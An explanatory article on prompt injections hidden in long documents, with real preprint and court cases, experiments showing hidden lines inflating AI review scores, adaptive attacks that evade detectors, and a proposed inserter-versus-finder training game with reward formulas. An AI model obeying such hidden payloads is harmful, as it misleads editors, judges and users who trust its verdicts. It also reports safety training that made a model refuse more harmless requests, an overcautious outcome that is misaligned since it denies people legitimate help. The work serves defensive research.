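# Training AI reviewers to find hidden instructions in long documents by pitting them against an attacker model

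## Hidden instructions in long documents and the idea of training a finder against an attacker

Prompt injection is text in material an AI system reads that is meant to make the system follow instructions its user did not give. The injected instruction is the payload, and the otherwise legitimate text around it, such as a contract, a scientific paper or a court filing, is the host document. A payload is easy to miss in a long host document, especially when the person relying on the AI system's summary or verdict never reads the original. One proposed remedy is a training game between two language models. An inserter plants payloads in long documents, and a finder learns to locate them and show them to a judge who has not read the whole text.

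### Cases from preprint servers and courts

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *Positive review only* reported that research papers from 14 academic institutions in eight countries contained hidden prompts. Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* puts the number of papers at 17, all of them preprints, which are manuscripts posted online before peer review. The authors used one or more lines of white or microscopic text to ask any AI system that read the paper for a favourable review.

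Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched the preprint server arXiv and found 18 papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers. Ten asked for a positive review, three for a recommendation to accept, and two for both, while three outlined strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. The 18 papers share six wordings, and Lin suspects that authors copied them from one another. The true number of papers is probably higher, because an author can include hidden instructions in the version sent to reviewers and delete them before posting the paper publicly. Some authors defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who use AI against the rules, but Lin argues that a trap doesn't need to ask for praise.

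On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in northern Brazil, punished two lawyers for a hidden instruction in a petition. Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, describes the ruling as the country's first public precedent of its kind. According to Marques, in *Prompt injection*, the AI tool that Brazilian labour courts use to help draft rulings found the instruction.

Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* quotes a Connecticut court's finding that a plaintiff without a lawyer filed a motion on 24 July 2026 with concealed text in tiny white type. The text told any AI model reading the motion to agree with it. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that someone at the court discovered it after noticing that the filing had more white space than the plaintiff's other papers. The court does not use AI to review filings,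 so the hidden text had no effect, but the judge sanctioned the attempt and made the plaintiff file on paper from then on. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the judge's observation that existing court rules on AI deal with unreliable output, whereas this plaintiff had corrupted the input. The judge added that an expert report or an opponent's document production could carry hidden instructions just as well.

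### How far a hidden line moves an AI reviewer

Some of these payloads may have no effect. 404 Media gave the Connecticut motion to ChatGPT, which proposed denying it. When the reporters asked about an injection, ChatGPT replied that it had noticed the text and ignored it, but a model's account of its own reasoning, given after a leading question, is weak evidence. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a simple test of a payload found in a real preprint. The model did not follow the request to leave out negatives, and the request for a positive review made no visible difference because the paper already got a very high rating without it, which left little room for an effect to show.

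Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment in *Give a Positive Review Only*. They drew 100 papers at random from the submissions to ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference, and had five models rate each paper from 1 to 10. They then added a payload in small white type at the bottom of each paper's last page and had the models rate the papers again. Four of the payloads came word for word from real preprints. In a second version, an attacker model read the review and rewrote the payload for up to three rounds to raise the rating.

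| Reviewer model | Clean paper | Strongest fixed payload | Rewritten payload, best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.03 | 8.94 | 9.84 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 7.06 | 9.86 | 10.00 |
| GPT-5 | 5.73 | 6.97 | 6.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.38 | 7.84 | 8.83 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.07 | 9.61 | 9.95 |

Human reviewers had given the same papers an average of 5.12. The last column somewhat overstates the attacker's success because it averages the highest rating each paper reached in any round, while the other columns average three ordinary reviews. Even so, the fixed payloads alone raised two models' ratings to within half a point of the maximum. Position made little difference for Gemini-2.5-Pro, whose ratings stayed between 8.90 and 8.97 whether the payload was on the first page, a middle page or the last.

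The experiment is limited by how its software read the PDFs: it extracted the text from each one, including the white letters, and passed it to the model. A system that looks at images of the pages would never see those letters.

In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 898 papers using a different disguise, a doctored font that shows a person harmless text while software extracts an instruction. Among papers that Gemini-3-Flash had rated below 8 when clean, the instruction raised 63 to 69 per cent to 8 or more, depending on the conference. For GPT-5.4 the figure never reached 5 per cent. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, they found that the instruction's position matters, and the end of the paper was the most effective place in their tests on Gemini-3-Flash. Susceptibility depends on the model, and the newer OpenAI models resist such blunt instructions well.

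Zhou and colleagues also tested a defence in which they told DeepSeek-Chat to look for manipulative instructions before scoring. It flagged 99 of 100 attacked papers and quoted the full payload for 91. The average rating fell from 10.00 to 7.27, close to the clean level. They then asked a generator for new payloads that would escape detection. The reviewer flagged only 24 of 100, and the average rose to 8.11. The detection prompt had listed phrases that occur in the preprint payloads, which may explain much of the first result. The second test is a mild example of an adaptive attack, meaning an attack developed against the particular defence being tested. Adaptive attackers usually also get feedback from the defence, but this generator did not.

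### Pointing a judge to the passage

Some hidden instructions are easy to catch without a trained reviewer. Lin recommends that journals compare the text software extracts from a file with the text visible on the rendered page. This comparison reveals white type and doctored fonts. It misses an instruction in ordinary black type on page 140, because the text is identical in both versions, so somebody has to read the page and recognize the instruction by its meaning.

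An editor or a court clerk often cannot read a long document in full, and the same is true of a small, cheap model that can take in only a limited amount of text. In the training game, the judge is such a person or weaker model and decides from the finder's report without reading the whole document. This can work because finding the hidden instructions, or payload, takes far more work than checking them. The finder may have to go through several hundred pages. It then quotes a span, which is the exact stretch of text it marks as the payload, and the judge can confirm in a minute that the words occur in the document and consider whom they address. If the finder reports that the document is clean, the judge has nothing comparable to check.

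*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate, an oversight method that relies on the same difference in effort. Two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who may know less than either of them. The argument is that neither debater has to be trustworthy, as long as each has a reason to expose the other's errors and can direct the judge to the step or passage where the opposing case fails. In a debate about hidden instructions, one debater maintains that the document is clean, and the finder contradicts it by quoting the hidden instruction. In experiments so far, whether debate helps judges reach better verdicts has varied with the task.

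### The training game

The proposal borrows from three established techniques. The first is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces an answer, a scoring rule gives it a numerical score, and an update makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Nobody has to write out the correct answer in advance, provided there is a reliable way to score attempts.

In self-play, a model trains against copies or relatives of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way, starting from the rules. Co-training is the broader term for training two opposed models together, each against current or past versions of the other.

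Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults, and automated red-teaming uses a model to do this. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) is the usual starting point for using one language model to attack another. Its attacker model wrote test questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier identified tens of thousands of offensive replies.

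In the game proposed here, the inserter receives a clean host document, writes a payload and chooses where to put it. The finder receives either the altered document or a clean one, and must report whether it contains a payload and, if so, where. The judge rules on the finder's report. The training program keeps the original, so it can identify exactly which words the inserter added and score every round without human labelling. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) also use known insertions to train a detector. They place a malicious sentence at a random point in a clean document, then label that sentence malicious and the rest benign.

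A finder's recall is the share of planted payloads it finds. Its false-alarm rate is the share of clean documents in which it reports a payload. Recall means little without the false-alarm rate, because a finder that flagged every document would miss nothing. The inserter's attack success rate is the share of attempts in which a payload makes the target system do what the attacker wanted.

### Why not train on a fixed collection of attacks?

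Existing collections of injection attacks are small, and models trained on them learn their peculiarities. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) examines BIPIA, a public benchmark of injections in emails, tables and similar material, and PIGuard, a widely used detector. PIGuard's training data contains word-for-word copies of 65 of the 75 text attacks in the training half of BIPIA.

With the duplicates removed, PIGuard still caught 95.1 per cent of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent on the half of the benchmark it had never seen, down from 97.9 per cent before. The paper's explanation is that the same generator produced both halves and that the attacks sit in the same kinds of content. A detector can therefore do well on attacks whose exact wording is new to it if their form is familiar. The paper's conclusion is that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training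 inputs.

The document around an instruction can change a detector's score. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that one detector gave an instruction a score of 0.523 on its own and 0.070 inside a document. The score should have risen, because embedding the instruction is what makes it an injection. Two versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 scored embedded hijacking instructions with harmless wording at 0.005 or less. On this evidence, it seems unwise to train a detector on short prompts and assume it will work on long documents.

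Unlike a fixed collection of examples, however large, an inserter that learns would keep producing new payloads inside realistic documents and would shift towards whatever the current finder misses.

### The doubt about what the finder learns

The PIGuard result also points to the main objection to the proposal. An inserter, like any other generator, uses some phrasings and hiding places more than others, and a finder trained against it for thousands of rounds may learn to recognise those and little else. The finder's recall during training would be high whether or not it could detect instructions hidden in other ways.

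Competition also doesn't guarantee varied attacks. The inserter gets its reward for beating the finder it currently faces, so it may settle on a few kinds of attack that work on that finder, a problem called mode collapse. The finder then adapts to those attacks, the inserter switches to others, and the finder may forget how to catch the earlier ones. Cross-play can reveal this cycle by testing every saved inserter against every saved finder, including pairs that never trained together. A stricter test keeps whole attack families out of training. An attack family is a group of payloads that share an encoding, a style of phrasing, a placement or a purpose.

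As of October 2026, no published system appears to train an inserter and a finder together on long documents and have a judge decide from the finder's report, though several come close. Liu and colleagues train a detector on paraphrased payloads, and it marks individual sentences, as a finder would. But their paraphrasing model gets no feedback from the detector and does not learn from round to round. They decline to train on existing adaptive benchmarks because the detector would overfit to them.

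*CoER* (2026) trains both the attacker and the defender. An untrained attacker wins too rarely to learn from its rewards, so it first learns from successful attacks that two other models produced. The attacker and defender then train against each other's current and earlier versions.

*CoDeL* (2026), which also develops a defender alongside an attacker, offers the most direct evidence on whether a defender's training carries over to attackers it has not met. It tested the finished defender, without retraining, on AutoDojo, a set of attacks that adapt to the defence they face. The attack success rate was 0.081, against 0.189 for the best rival defence. On a second adaptive set, ASPI, it was 0.124 against 0.1745. So some of the training can carry over, but how much is less certain, because both sets build on AgentDojo, the benchmark of office-style tasks on which the defender had trained. The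 defender therefore met new payloads in familiar surroundings. The tests also measured whether an AI agent obeyed the attacker, whereas a finder must locate the payload in a long document and convince a judge that it is there.

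## The rules and rewards of the training game

Nobody appears to have published rules for the whole game, so the procedure and formulas below are an illustration assembled from published work. That work covers systems that plant bugs in code, critics trained on planted flaws, rewards that let a model decline to answer, and safety training in which an attacker and a defender learn together.

### One round of the game

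1. The training program draws a host document from a collection it presumes to be clean, along with a task a user might set, such as summarising a contract.
2. At random, the program either leaves the document clean or passes it to the inserter with a goal, for example that the summary should omit a penalty clause.
3. If the inserter has the document, it writes a payload that serves the goal and chooses where to put it.
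4. The program checks that the payload is valid. If it isn't, the round ends and the finder never sees the document.
5. The finder reads the document, with no sign of whether it is clean, and either quotes a span or declares the document clean.
6. The judge reads the finder's report and upholds or rejects the accusation.
7. The program scores both sides against its own record of the insertion and updates both models.

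The program can update the models together or in turns. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains a chatbot against an attacker and freezes the chatbot while the attacker trains. Either way, a model gets its score only at the end of a round, as in *CoER*, so it has to learn by trial and error which of its many choices led to that score.

In this version, accusations are scored against the program's record, and the judge's ruling does not affect the scores. Rewarding the finder for convincing the judge would encourage it to make false accusations persuasive. Under this scoring, a false accusation receives the same penalty however persuasive it is.

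### Why the program knows the answer

Planting the payload helps mainly because the program has the correct answer before the finder starts reading. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues used the same advantage in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) to train CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that points out faults in code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and then rank several critiques of it. With unedited code, a contractor may be unable to tell whether an obscure criticism is correct, and may overlook a serious fault that every critique missed. A contractor who has just planted a bug can check each critique against a description of it. When the researchers also collected rankings for unedited code, contractors agreed with one another less and the resulting critics performed worse.

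These contractors were in effect human inserters. The researchers gave them access to a critic model and asked them to confirm that it missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. They did not enforce this requirement strictly, but it still made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

However, the program's record can wrongly list a document as clean. The 18 papers with hidden instructions that Lin studied were on a public server, and if the program used one as a host document, it would penalise the finder for correctly quoting the instruction. The host documents therefore need screening before training starts.

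The finder might also learn to detect the edit, from an abrupt change of style or a trace in the file's metadata, and ignore what the inserted text means. McAleese and colleagues checked for this problem by training separate models to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code, and found that small models struggled. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that plants bugs and repairs them. The system erases the code's version history before the repair starts, because the history would reveal the original. A program working on documents could also erase their editing history. It could add harmless sentences to some of the documents it counts as clean, so that an insertion alone would not be evidence of an attack.

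### Checking the payload

Systems that plant bugs in code have well-developed checks. *SWE-growth* (2026) applies three in order. The original code must run and pass the target tests, the edit must apply and obey limits on what it changes, and the edited code must fail the target tests. The system keeps the bug only if all three checks succeed and other designated tests still pass.

Wei and colleagues add a check called inverse mutation testing. When a bug involves edits to several files, the program restores one file at a time and runs the tests again. If restoring a file doesn't make any failing test pass, that file's edit was unnecessary, and the program rejects the bug.

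Much the same sequence would work for documents. It needs a test reader, a language model that carries out the user's task. The test reader first works from the clean document and must do the task properly. The inserter may then add text up to a set length but must leave every original word in place. *GPT-Red* (2026), an automated red-teaming system, similarly lets its attacker edit only a designated part of the input. The test reader then works from the altered document and must follow the payload. Because a language model's output varies, the program should require the test reader to follow the payload in most of several readings.

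Finally, the program removes the payload and confirms that the effect disappears. If it also removes one sentence at a time, it can identify which sentences cause the effect and record the shortest span the finder should quote.

A test reader that is too easily fooled would accept payloads that no current system would follow, while a very resistant one would reject nearly everything and leave the inserter with almost no successes to learn from. Li and colleagues' instruction rarely worked on GPT-5.4, which suggests that the newest models might be too resistant for an inserter's early training.

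### The scores

Three conditions determine the inserter's score. Let V be 1 if the payload obeys the rules, S be 1 if it steers the test reader, and F be 1 if the finder quotes it, with each being 0 otherwise. Then:

inserter's score = V × S × (1 − F)

Because the terms are multiplied, the inserter scores 1 only if the payload is valid, works and goes unfound.

The finder scores 1 for a correct span and 0 for declaring a document clean. It loses a penalty, L, for a false accusation, which includes quoting the wrong passage of a document that does hold a payload. With L set to 3, the possible outcomes are:

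| Document | Finder's report | Inserter | Finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds a working payload | Quotes the payload | 0 | 1 |
| Holds a working payload | Declares the document clean | 1 | 0 |
| Holds a working payload | Quotes another passage | 1 | −3 |
| Clean | Declares the document clean | not playing | 0 |
| Clean | Quotes any passage | not playing | −3 |

Under these rules, the inserter earns most from payloads that the finder never finds. Wei and colleagues instead penalize their bug planter for bugs that are never repaired. The model attempts each repair several times, and s is the share of attempts that succeed. An invalid bug scores −1. A valid bug scores −0.8 if all attempts succeed or all fail, and 1 − 1.8s otherwise. A bug repaired in a quarter of attempts therefore scores 0.55, while one repaired in three quarters scores −0.35.

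This formula steers the planter towards bugs that are hard but possible to repair. The same formula for documents would ensure that the finder had some successes to learn from, but it would also discourage the inserter from using its best hiding places. The choice of formula may not matter much, since performance was almost as good when Wei and colleagues replaced it with a plain reward of 1 for valid bugs and −1 for invalid ones. They suspect that a single noisy success rate gives the planter too little information about what makes a bug hard. For documents, this suggests putting more effort into the validity checks than into tuning the inserter's reward.

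### When the finder should accuse

Suppose the finder has settled on its most suspicious passage and puts the probability that it is a payload at p. If it accuses, it gains 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p. If it declares the document clean, it scores 0. Accusing is therefore the better choice when

p − (1 − p)L > 0, which is the same as p > L/(1 + L).

For a penalty of L = 3, the threshold is 3/4, or 0.75. An accusation earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average at p = 0.8, and 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points at p = 0.7. A penalty of 1 would lower the threshold to 0.5, and a penalty of 9 would raise it to 0.9.

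*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) derives the same threshold for a model that may answer a question or say that it doesn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) starts from the threshold and derives the penalty. If a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds t, the penalty for a mistake should be t/(1 − t), which is 3 for t = 0.75. A court that wanted accusations only above 90 per cent confidence would need a penalty of 9.

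The threshold for accusing rises if a correct "clean" verdict also earns a point. *SOPO* (2026), which trains a model to mark unsupported statements in a text, gives the full reward of 1 when the text has no such statements and the model marks none. Suppose the finder has only one suspicious passage, and the document is clean if that passage is innocent. Declaring it clean would then earn 1 − p on average, so with L = 3 the finder should accuse only when p exceeds 0.8. The designer would have to lower L to 2 to keep the threshold at 0.75.

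Training doesn't reliably produce a model that follows the threshold. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a model on problems with numerical answers, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. Before training, the model was right about 70 per cent of the time, so the break-even penalty was 2.34. When trained with a quarter of that penalty, it declined 1 to 3 per cent of new problems. When trained with four times the break-even penalty, it declined at least 99 per cent, including every problem it had previously solved in all eight attempts.

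In the early rounds of the game, a finder that is right in 40 per cent of its accusations would break even at a penalty of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. With L = 3 from the start, it might learn to declare every document clean. It would probably be better to start with a small penalty and increase it as the finder's accusations become more accurate.

It also seems difficult to change the threshold after training by stating a new one in the prompt. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave 12 versions of small open models short factual questions and told them how confident they had to be before answering. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line included, raising the required confidence from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point.

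Moon also fine-tuned a model on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31 per cent of questions at 0.5 but only 17 per cent at 0.3, a more lenient threshold that was not used in training. At a threshold of 0.75, asking the model to keep replies to a few words raised its answer rate from 1 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

Alternatively, the finder can report a probability and a separate program can apply the threshold. Moon tried this with probabilities he had corrected against known answers, and at a threshold of 0.5 it worked better than the "I abstain" line. But when he took the correction from one set of questions and applied it to a harder-to-match set at a threshold of 0.75, the results were worse than declining every question. A correction based on contracts might fail in the same way on scientific papers. Any correction made in training must also allow for payloads being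 much rarer in ordinary documents.

### What goes wrong when a rule is missing

If the program doesn't test whether a payload steers anyone, the inserter can score a point by adding a bland sentence about delivery dates, which the finder will reasonably pass over. The finder gets a point only for quoting such sentences, so it learns to flag any sentence that seems slightly out of place. Both models may improve their scores without learning anything about injected instructions.

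A steering test alone leaves another loophole, because if the inserter is allowed to delete or scramble the document, the test reader may follow the payload only because little else is left. Real attackers need to keep the document intact, since a garbled contract would make someone look more closely. *Learning to Inject* (2026) trains an attacker with a two-part reward based on whether the AI agent carries out the injected action and whether it still completes the user's original task. An outside attacker often can't observe the user's task, but a training program runs the test reader itself and can check both outcomes. In the contract example, a successful attack would make the summary omit the penalty clause but still get the parties, dates and prices right.

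With no penalty for false accusations, L is 0 and so is the threshold. The finder does best to accuse every document, since an accusation can earn a point but can't lose one. CriticGPT shows a milder form of this problem. Its longer critiques tended to catch more of the planted bugs, but they were also more likely to include invented bugs and trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues dealt with this partly after training, by generating 28 versions of each critique and choosing among them with a formula that could be adjusted to favour critiques with more quoted passages more or less strongly.

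The finder could also quote ten pages that contain the payload, which would leave the judge to search for it. An exact-match rule would prevent this, but it would treat a quotation with one extra word as a complete failure. SOPO uses an F1 score, which combines the share of the quoted text that belongs to the payload with the share of the payload that is quoted. If the score is counted in words, a finder that quoted 25 words including a full 20-word payload would score 0.89, and one that quoted 200 words including it would score 0.18.

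*EAGER* (2026), which trains models to extract events from text, penalises extra words more heavily. When a quotation contains the whole correct span, it takes the overlap between the two and subtracts the number of extra words divided by the length of the correct span. If no words repeat, the 25-word quotation scores 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55 and the 200-word quotation scores 0. The heavier penalty seems preferable for a judge with little time.

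Legitimate instructions are the hardest case. Manuals, application forms and exam papers are full of commands, and a manual might reasonably include an instruction to list the safety warnings first in any summary. That sentence could pass the steering test by changing a test reader's output, even though the user wouldn't object to it. If the program records it as an attack, the finder learns to treat ordinary commands as suspicious. The false-accusation penalty can't correct this, because the record itself is wrong.

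The program must therefore also check that the payload makes the test reader depart from what the user asked for. A person or a model has to judge this, so this part of the answer is less certain than the location of the inserted words. The clean documents should also include many manuals and forms, so that the finder loses points for flagging them.

### Whether the two scores should be exact opposites

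The scores in the table are nearly zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. The inserter and finder split a single point whenever the finder quotes the payload or declares the altered document clean. False accusations are an exception because the finder loses 3 points, but the inserter earns no more than it would for an ordinary miss.

If the inserter's score were the finder's score with the sign reversed, the inserter would get 0 when the finder missed the payload and 3 when the finder flagged a harmless passage. The inserter would score highest by surrounding a payload with harmless text that looks like an injection, and it might never learn to hide payloads well.

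Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about chatbots in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. In their system, AdvGame, an attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewords it without changing its meaning. The defender should answer harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe, related information. If the attacker's reward were the reverse of the defender's, the attacker could succeed by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good deflection. Paulus and colleagues argue that this makes the attacker's job too easy and leaves the defender poorly trained.

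The attacker is rewarded when the defender answers a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so it has to make one kind of request look like the other. A separate check ensures that a rewording that changes the request's meaning never scores higher than one that preserves it.

The same idea could extend to documents meant to stay clean. The inserter would add legitimate instructions that the finder is likely to mistake for payloads, and a check would confirm that they were legitimate. The finder would then train on difficult innocent passages, and the inserter would still have to hide real payloads in the other rounds.

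AdvGame differs from earlier systems in other ways too. A judge model compares two responses and chooses the better one, because language models compare responses more reliably than they score them. The attacker and defender both produce their training examples using a running average of their recent weights, which makes training steadier. Paulus and colleagues compare AdvGame with Self-RedTeam, a zero-sum system in which one set of weights plays both roles. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent, on three collections of attack prompts.

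| Training method | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame, trained on scores | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| AdvGame, trained on comparisons | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| The same, with an attacker that does not improve | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| The same, with comparisons derived from separate scores | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
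| The same, without averaged weights | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

The full system did much better than Self-RedTeam, but the separate objectives may account for only part of the gain. The version trained on scores is the most similar to Self-RedTeam, differing mainly in its separate objectives and separate weights. It did much better than Self-RedTeam on WildJailbreak but only slightly better on the other two collections. Removing the averaged weights from the full system hurt performance more than any other change in the table, and the system then did worse than Self-RedTeam on two of the three collections. None of these comparisons changes only the zero-sum rule.

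AdvGame also held up well against some attacks developed against the finished defender. PAIR, a method that uses a language model to rewrite prompts, succeeded against it 7.2 per cent of the time on Qwen, compared with 37.2 per cent for Self-RedTeam. GCG, which produces unreadable strings of characters, succeeded slightly more often against AdvGame (25.3 per cent) than against Self-RedTeam (23.4 per cent). Paulus and colleagues had trained AdvGame only against natural-language attacks.

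AdvGame training made another model, Llama3.1-8B, safer but reduced its compliance with harmless WildJailbreak requests from 98.8 to 69.9 per cent. Self-RedTeam's result was similar, at 72.8 per cent. On XSTest, another set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, AdvGame raised compliance from 84.4 to 88.0 per cent. A finder could likewise learn to wrongly flag manuals and forms, even if its training includes deliberately difficult harmless examples. One test set of legitimate instructions would not be enough to rule this out.

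*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), which introduced Self-RedTeam, argues for a zero-sum game. Its theoretical argument is that at equilibrium, when neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the defender responds safely to every attack prompt, provided that a bare refusal scores zero. A practical argument is that a zero-sum attacker has a reason to look for any weakness that lowers the defender's score, including kinds the designers did not foresee, while an attacker with separate goals looks only for the failures on its list. For example, a defender that can be made to produce gibberish has a fault worth finding.

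The disagreement is largely about whether training gets close to equilibrium. If it did, the finder would eventually learn to ignore decoys, and the inserter would have to return to hiding payloads. If training stops well before that point, the finder will have trained mostly on decoys. Practical systems often mix the two approaches. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, the defender's reward on harmful requests is 1 minus the attacker's success, but the attacker also receives auxiliary rewards that help it learn while successes are rare.

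Separate objectives look like the better starting point for the finder, because its main failures are already known (missing a payload, quoting the wrong passage or flagging a clean document) and the designers can set a penalty for each. The AdvGame results support this choice only weakly, because they come from chatbots and do not isolate the effect of the zero-sum rule.

### One model or two

The inserter and finder could be two separate models, or one model given different instructions for each role. Wei and colleagues use a single model with 32 billion parameters to plant and repair bugs. Training raised its success rate by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Training only on planting bugs made the model worse at repairs, and training only on repairs, with bugs saved from earlier runs, worked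 less well than training on both. Wei and colleagues suggest that planting a good bug teaches the model something about code, since it must work out which tests pass and how to break a function in a meaningful way. But the saved bugs did not adapt to the model as it improved, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from sharing weights between the two roles.

Paulus and colleagues argue that the attacker and defender should have separate weights when their roles conflict. An update that improves the attacker may damage the defender, and a shared model may learn to refuse to write attacks at all. They also point out that a model which writes harmful attacks when given the right prompt is unsafe to deploy as a chatbot. This objection matters less for a finder, which quotes passages to a judge, but anyone who obtained a shared model would also have a trained inserter.

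Separate weights also let the designers start each role from a different model. Llama3.1-8B refused to write attacks because of its safety training, so Paulus and colleagues used a version with its refusals removed as the attacker and the ordinary version as the defender. Separate models take more memory, but a single model that both wrote and searched for the hidden instructions might just learn to recognise its own phrasing.

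## How a finder searches a long document and locates a payload

The scoring rules reward the finder for quoting the right span but don't specify how to search several hundred pages for it. Most evidence on how to search comes from injection detectors and from tools that remove payloads from a text before another model reads it.

The finder has to say whether a document is contaminated, mark where, and explain what the hidden text would make a reader do, and each task is harder than the one before. A detector can do well at the first task and badly at the second. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested DataSentinel, which asks a model to repeat a secret key and detects an injected instruction when the instruction distracts the model from doing so. Under one standard attack, DataSentinel rarely misjudged whole texts but missed 81 per cent of the contaminated segments when it judged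 each segment alone.

Explaining is harder still, because an instruction addressed to an AI system may be harmless. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, built 504 instructions about contracts, varying what each one asked for independently of its wording. They tested 11 guards, which are small classifiers that screen text before a larger model reads it. The guard that best distinguished harmful instructions from harmless ones flagged the harmful ones 27.9 percentage points more often. The gap was 94.3 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 97.9 points for Claude Opus 4.8, general models prompted to consider an instruction's target and effect. The test scored only verdicts, but a detector that reacts mainly to wording has little basis for explaining why an instruction is harmful. In the training game, the program could check the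 finder's explanation against the goal it gave the inserter.

### Scoring a span

Suppose a payload occupies words 101 to 120 of a contract and the finder marks words 111 to 140. The two stretches share ten words.

- Span precision is the share of the marked words that belong to the payload: 10/30, or 0.33.
- Span recall is the share of the payload that the finder marked: 10/20, or 0.5.
- Overlap, also called the Jaccard coefficient or intersection over union, divides the shared words by all the words in either stretch: 10/40, or 0.25.

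Span recall differs from the finder's recall, which counts whole payloads.

Some published scores ignore position. Jia and colleagues count a marked word as correct if it appears anywhere in the payload, so a common word from another page can earn credit. They also use ROUGE-L, which combines precision and recall but counts only words that the marked text and the payload share in the same order. A judge has to look the quotation up, so the training program should score positions, which it has on record.

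### PromptLocate step by step

PromptLocate starts once a detector has flagged a text. It assumes that a payload consists of an injected instruction and, often, injected data for it to work on, such as a sentence to classify.

PromptLocate first splits the text into segments. Within each sentence, it compares the embeddings of neighbouring words (lists of numbers that represent their meanings) and starts a new segment where the similarity falls below a threshold. Splitting only at full stops would leave legitimate text and payload in the same segment whenever the payload begins mid-sentence. In a test with payloads at random positions, 72 per cent of the segments that contained injected words contained nothing else, compared with 55 per cent with sentence splitting.

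In the second step, PromptLocate looks for injected instructions using a version of DataSentinel that Jia and colleagues retrained on fragments. An instruction may run across several segments, none of which looks suspicious alone, so the detector reads the text from the beginning up to a given segment. PromptLocate searches for the earliest segment at which the detector flags the text. If there are eight segments and the instruction becomes recognisable in the fifth, the detector passes segments 1–4, flags 1–6 and then flags 1–5, so PromptLocate identifies the fifth segment in three queries. It then sets that segment aside and repeats the search until the detector passes everything that remains.

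The third step looks for injected data, which the detector tends to overlook because it reacts to instructions. The candidates are the segments between two flagged instructions or after the last one. A small language model, GPT-2, estimates how probable the later text is with and without them:

inconsistency = log P(later text | task and earlier clean text) − log P(later text | task, earlier clean text and candidates)

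A positive score means the candidates make the later text less likely, which suggests they don't belong in the document. PromptLocate looks for runs of candidates that have a positive score and whose removal leaves text the detector passes. It marks the shortest such run, or all the candidates if there is none.

Jia and colleagues tested the method on 11 datasets. Seven come from OpenPromptInjection, a benchmark of language tasks such as spam detection and summarisation, and four are the AgentDojo environments. They used eight existing attacks, seven on OpenPromptInjection and one on AgentDojo. On OpenPromptInjection, precision and recall were between 0.95 and 1.00 for every attack, but the AgentDojo results varied more.

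| AgentDojo environment | Precision | Recall | Attack success before removal | Attack success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Travel | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Slack | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Workspace | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

In the Slack environment, PromptLocate found only 73 per cent of the payload's words, but removing them stopped nearly all the attacks, so they evidently included the words the attacks depended on. The remaining words still did some harm, since the agent's score on its users' own tasks recovered only to 0.71, compared with 0.90 without an attack.

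Jia and colleagues also designed eight adaptive attacks. Four target the segmentation, two the detector and two the search for injected data. ROUGE-L stayed between 0.86 and 0.96. The two lowest scores came from the attacks on the search, which break its assumptions that injected data follows the injected instruction and looks out of place.

Retraining the detector and searching in groups both raise ROUGE-L, but each helps less when the other is already in place. With the original DataSentinel, ROUGE-L was 0.55 when the detector judged segments one at a time and 0.92 with the group search. With the retrained version, the scores were 0.96 and 0.97.

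If an attack fools the detector, PromptLocate doesn't start its search. It is also of little use against text that misleads without giving an instruction, such as an invented complaint added to a favourable book review.

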